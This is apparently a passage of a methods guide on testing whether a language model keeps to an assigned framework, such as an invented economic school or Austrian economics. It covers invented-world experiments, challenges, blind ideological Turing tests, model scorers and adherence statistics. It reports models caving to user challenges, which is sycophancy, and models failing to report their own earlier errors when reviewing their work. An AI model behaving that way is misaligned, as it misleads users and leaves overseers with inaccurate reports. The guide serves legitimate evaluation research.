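Suppose an invented school holds that slumps happen because people stay in the same job for too long, and that a slump ends once 20% of workers have changed employers. Its followers would oppose subsidies that help firms keep their staff, and would support grants for workers who move. If 5% of workers change employers each quarter, the slump should last four quarters. A model that recommends the subsidies has returned to its default view, since the school has no literature from which it could have learned that answer.

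Zhang's experiment is the closest published example. It used Aristotelian physics and two invented worlds. In one invented world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a block stops as soon as nothing is pushing it. In the other, Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts at each world. They read 10 to 12 descriptions of events, worked out the rules, rewrote them in a usable form, and predicted what would happen in new situations.

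The models succeeded in 6 of 15 attempts in the first invented world, 6 of 15 with Aristotelian physics, and none of 15 in Decay World. In the first world, Gemini reverted to the real law of motion in four of five attempts. With Aristotelian physics, which textbooks mostly mention to refute it, GPT-5.5 succeeded in four of five attempts, Claude in two and Gemini in none.

All 60 numerical predictions in Decay World had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, typically because the model had calculated the change using a relation from ordinary physics. Questions about whether something would rise or fall would not have revealed these errors. A test of an economic school should therefore include some questions about how large an effect will be or how long it will last.

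These results don't measure adherence directly, because the models had to discover the rules for themselves. A test of adherence should state the rules. Five attempts per model are also too few to rank the models. An invented framework also has to be consistent, and it's easy to write one that isn't. For example, the rule "everything measurable loses 1%" contradicts itself, because a square whose sides shrink by 1% loses about 2% of its area.

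Unfamiliar material also makes questions harder, even when there is no default answer to return to. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with invented ones, checking online that the new names didn't already exist. All nine models they tested did worse on reasoning questions about the invented versions, by up to 15.7 percentage points on some kinds of question, but their wrong answers were rarely the ones that were true of the original. A lower score on an invented school therefore isn't drift unless the wrong answers match the default. Testing a second invented school whose conclusions agree with the default would show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity alone.

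An invented rubric can be even simpler. If the rule is to deduct a mark for every sentence with an even number of words, a short program can check the model's marks.

### Step 7: Add challenges, length and interruptions

After the model answers, the tester challenges it in two separate copies of the conversation. In one, the tester points out that most economists disagree, and in the other, the tester complains that a real Austrian School economist would go further. If the model gives way to both challenges, that suggests sycophancy, but if it gives way only to the first, that suggests drift toward the consensus.

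To test the effect of conversation length, the tester asks some conflict items at the start of a conversation and others after 10, 20 and 40 turns. Some of the turns in between should be unrelated tasks, such as editing a letter or converting a recipe, because people use models this way and these tasks may bring back the model's usual character. A conversation of the same length with no framework assigned shows whether the model's default answers have also changed.

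Real Austrians sometimes change their minds, so a test shouldn't require the model to resist every challenge. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) proposes giving people and simulated people the same balanced information and comparing how far each group's opinions move. A simulated person can start with the same opinion as a real person and still react differently to new information.

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that counter-arguments made models with political personas stick more closely to their ideology but also produce more extreme content. A higher adherence score after a challenge may therefore reflect exaggeration, so the tester should check whether the model has started to fail the agreement items.

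Asking the model whether it stayed within the framework isn't a substitute for these tests. When Zhang's models reviewed their own work, they reported no earlier error in 22 of the 30 attempts that contained one.

### Step 8: Have adherents judge the answers blind

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *ideological Turing test* on the website Econlib (2011), after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but not the reverse. His test puts one pretender in a chat room with five real believers. Other believers question them for an hour and then vote on who the pretender is. To test a model, researchers could tell it to reason as an Austrian economist and put it in the room with five real ones. Questioners who guessed at random would pick out the model one time in six.

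People can pass an easy version of the Ideological Turing Test without much understanding. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which 902 Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, with about half pretending. Another 746 people tried to spot the fakes, and neither party's members did better than chance at recognising their own side. The statements did differ, since a statistical program got about 70% right. To make the test harder, Experimental History suggests asking for 1,000 words or letting the judges ask questions. When the test is about a school of thought, the judges should ask about new cases, because anyone can memorise a summary.

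Judges may fail to spot the pretender because they are bad at judging. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish in which the judges' final verdicts were right in 47% of 36 games, wrong in 44% and undecided in the rest. The paper acknowledges that these figures alone can't distinguish a skilful model from weak judges.

Including a human pretender helps show whether the judges can detect imitation. If Austrian judges can't identify a Keynesian posing as an Austrian, their failure to identify the model means little. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Who are you?*, testing a system built to imitate one of the paper's authors in text chats. Judges who knew the author picked the system over the author's friends in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs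 reliably from chance. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a test in which imitations of a person did far better with strangers than with acquaintances, which is a good reason to use judges who belong to the school.

The same design works for the teacher. A colleague and the model each mark a set of essays by the rubric. The teacher, who marked the same essays a month earlier, compares both sets of marks with the originals without knowing which set is the model's. If the model's marks are as close to the originals as the colleague's, the model has done about as well as one can reasonably expect.

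Judges might recognise the model by its prose without considering its economics. This is less of a problem than it used to be. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. It still makes sense to give all the answers a similar length and format, and to ask judges which participant isn't an Austrian rather than which is a machine.

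Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists passing the ideological Turing test as one aim for Claude. But its evaluation measures whether models respond equally well to matched requests from opposing political sides, and another model grades the responses. No published test seems to have asked members of a school of thought to judge a model's reasoning against their colleagues' without knowing which was which.

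### When a model does the scoring

Human scoring is slow, so testers will often want a model to do it. But the scorer may share the default view of the model it is scoring and mistake a Keynesian recommendation for a sensible Austrian one. Agreement between two model scorers wouldn't reveal this mistake. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of judgements of even-handedness, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

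A scorer that works for one framework may also fail for another. Zhang used a Claude judge and a GPT judge and had their disagreements checked by hand. The check favoured the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disagreements on Aristotelian physics, but the Claude judge in 10 of 12 in the first invented world.

The bias can also favour arguments against the default. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a model judge rated arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported when they contradicted the debating models' prior beliefs.

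Testers can check a model scorer against a human panel by leaving out one member at a time and comparing how well that person and the model each agree with the rest. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judging arguments about a ban on single-use plastics did at least as well as the omitted person 84.1% of the time. For Austrian economics, the panel must consist of adherents of the Austrian school, because agreement with a panel from the general public would only show that the model shares the public's standards.

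### From raw answers to an adherence score

Suppose the test has 200 multiple-choice conflict items. In the second default run, the model gives the Austrian answer to 10 of them. With the framework assigned, it gives the Austrian answer to 162, which are the same 10 and 152 others. If the school's own answers count as 200 out of 200, then:

adherence score = (162 − 10) ÷ (200 − 10) = 152 ÷ 190 = 0.80

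Because the original 10 answers didn't change, the score is the share of the other 190 that moved to the Austrian answer. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a proportion therefore applies:

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 190) = 0.029

95% interval = 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.029, or about 0.74 to 0.86

If some of the original 10 had changed, the tester could use a *bootstrap* instead. A computer draws 200 items at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval.

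If 26 of the 38 remaining answers match the default and 12 match neither view, only the 26 can be drift. The Austrians may also disagree with the answer key. If they typically choose its answer on 190 of the 200 items, a fairer score is (162 − 10) ÷ (190 − 10), or 0.84.

The interval also assumes that the items are independent. If the 200 items are ten questions about each of 20 recessions, a model that misreads one recession may get all ten of its questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same recession, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, and the interval widens to about 0.70 to 0.90. The bootstrap should then resample whole recessions, as Tighidet and colleagues did with whole documents. *evalci* (2026) cites work in which allowing for repeated answers to the same question more than tripled the standard error.

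### How many questions are enough

A tester may want to know whether adherence falls from 90% at the start of a conversation to 80% after 40 turns. By convention, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its *power*) and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of items needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

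Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power, while p₁ and p₂ are the two adherence rates. With rates of 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 items per condition. Smaller differences take many more items to detect. Telling 80% from 85% takes about 900 per condition.

Using the same items in both conditions can reduce the number of items needed. McNemar's test, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses in its power calculations, is based only on the items whose result changes. If the model gets 12% of the items right only at the start and 2% right only after 40 turns, about 110 items are enough to detect the drop.

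Repeating each question also helps when the model's answers vary. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), collecting ten answers to each question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The benefit is smaller when the answers barely change. At the lowest randomness setting, most of the models Aldahoul and colleagues tested gave nearly the same answers every time.

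A teacher is unlikely to mark 400 essays for a test, but 40 essays make 780 pairs. Pairs that share an essay aren't independent, so the bootstrap should resample essays instead of pairs.

### What each pattern of results would mean

| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The model can't state or recognise the framework, and its errors point in no particular direction | Ignorance |
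| It knows the real framework and follows the invented one, but gives default answers on the real one | Drift, perhaps because of the training data's arguments against the school |
| It gives default answers under both the real and the invented framework | General difficulty in reasoning from premises that conflict with its default view |
| It does worse on the invented framework, but the wrong answers don't match the default | Difficulty with unfamiliar material, not drift |
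| It uses the framework's vocabulary but gives default conclusions | Superficial adoption of the framework |
| Its conclusions are right but stay the same when a relevant premise changes | Memory of the school's positions |
| It does well on conflict items but fails agreement items, or goes further than adherents would | Caricature |
| It gives way to challenges from either side | Sycophancy |
| It gives way only to challenges that favour the default | Drift under pressure |
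| Adherence falls over a long conversation and recovers after a reminder | The instruction has lost influence |
| It tells the user that its answer no longer follows the framework | Stated departure, which should be counted separately from drift |
| Its score is high, but adherents easily pick it out | The questions missed something, or its writing style gave it away |
| Adherents can't pick out the model or a human pretender | The judges or their questions are too weak to show anything |
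| Adherents pick out the human pretender but not the model, and its score is high | Good evidence that the model reasons within the framework |
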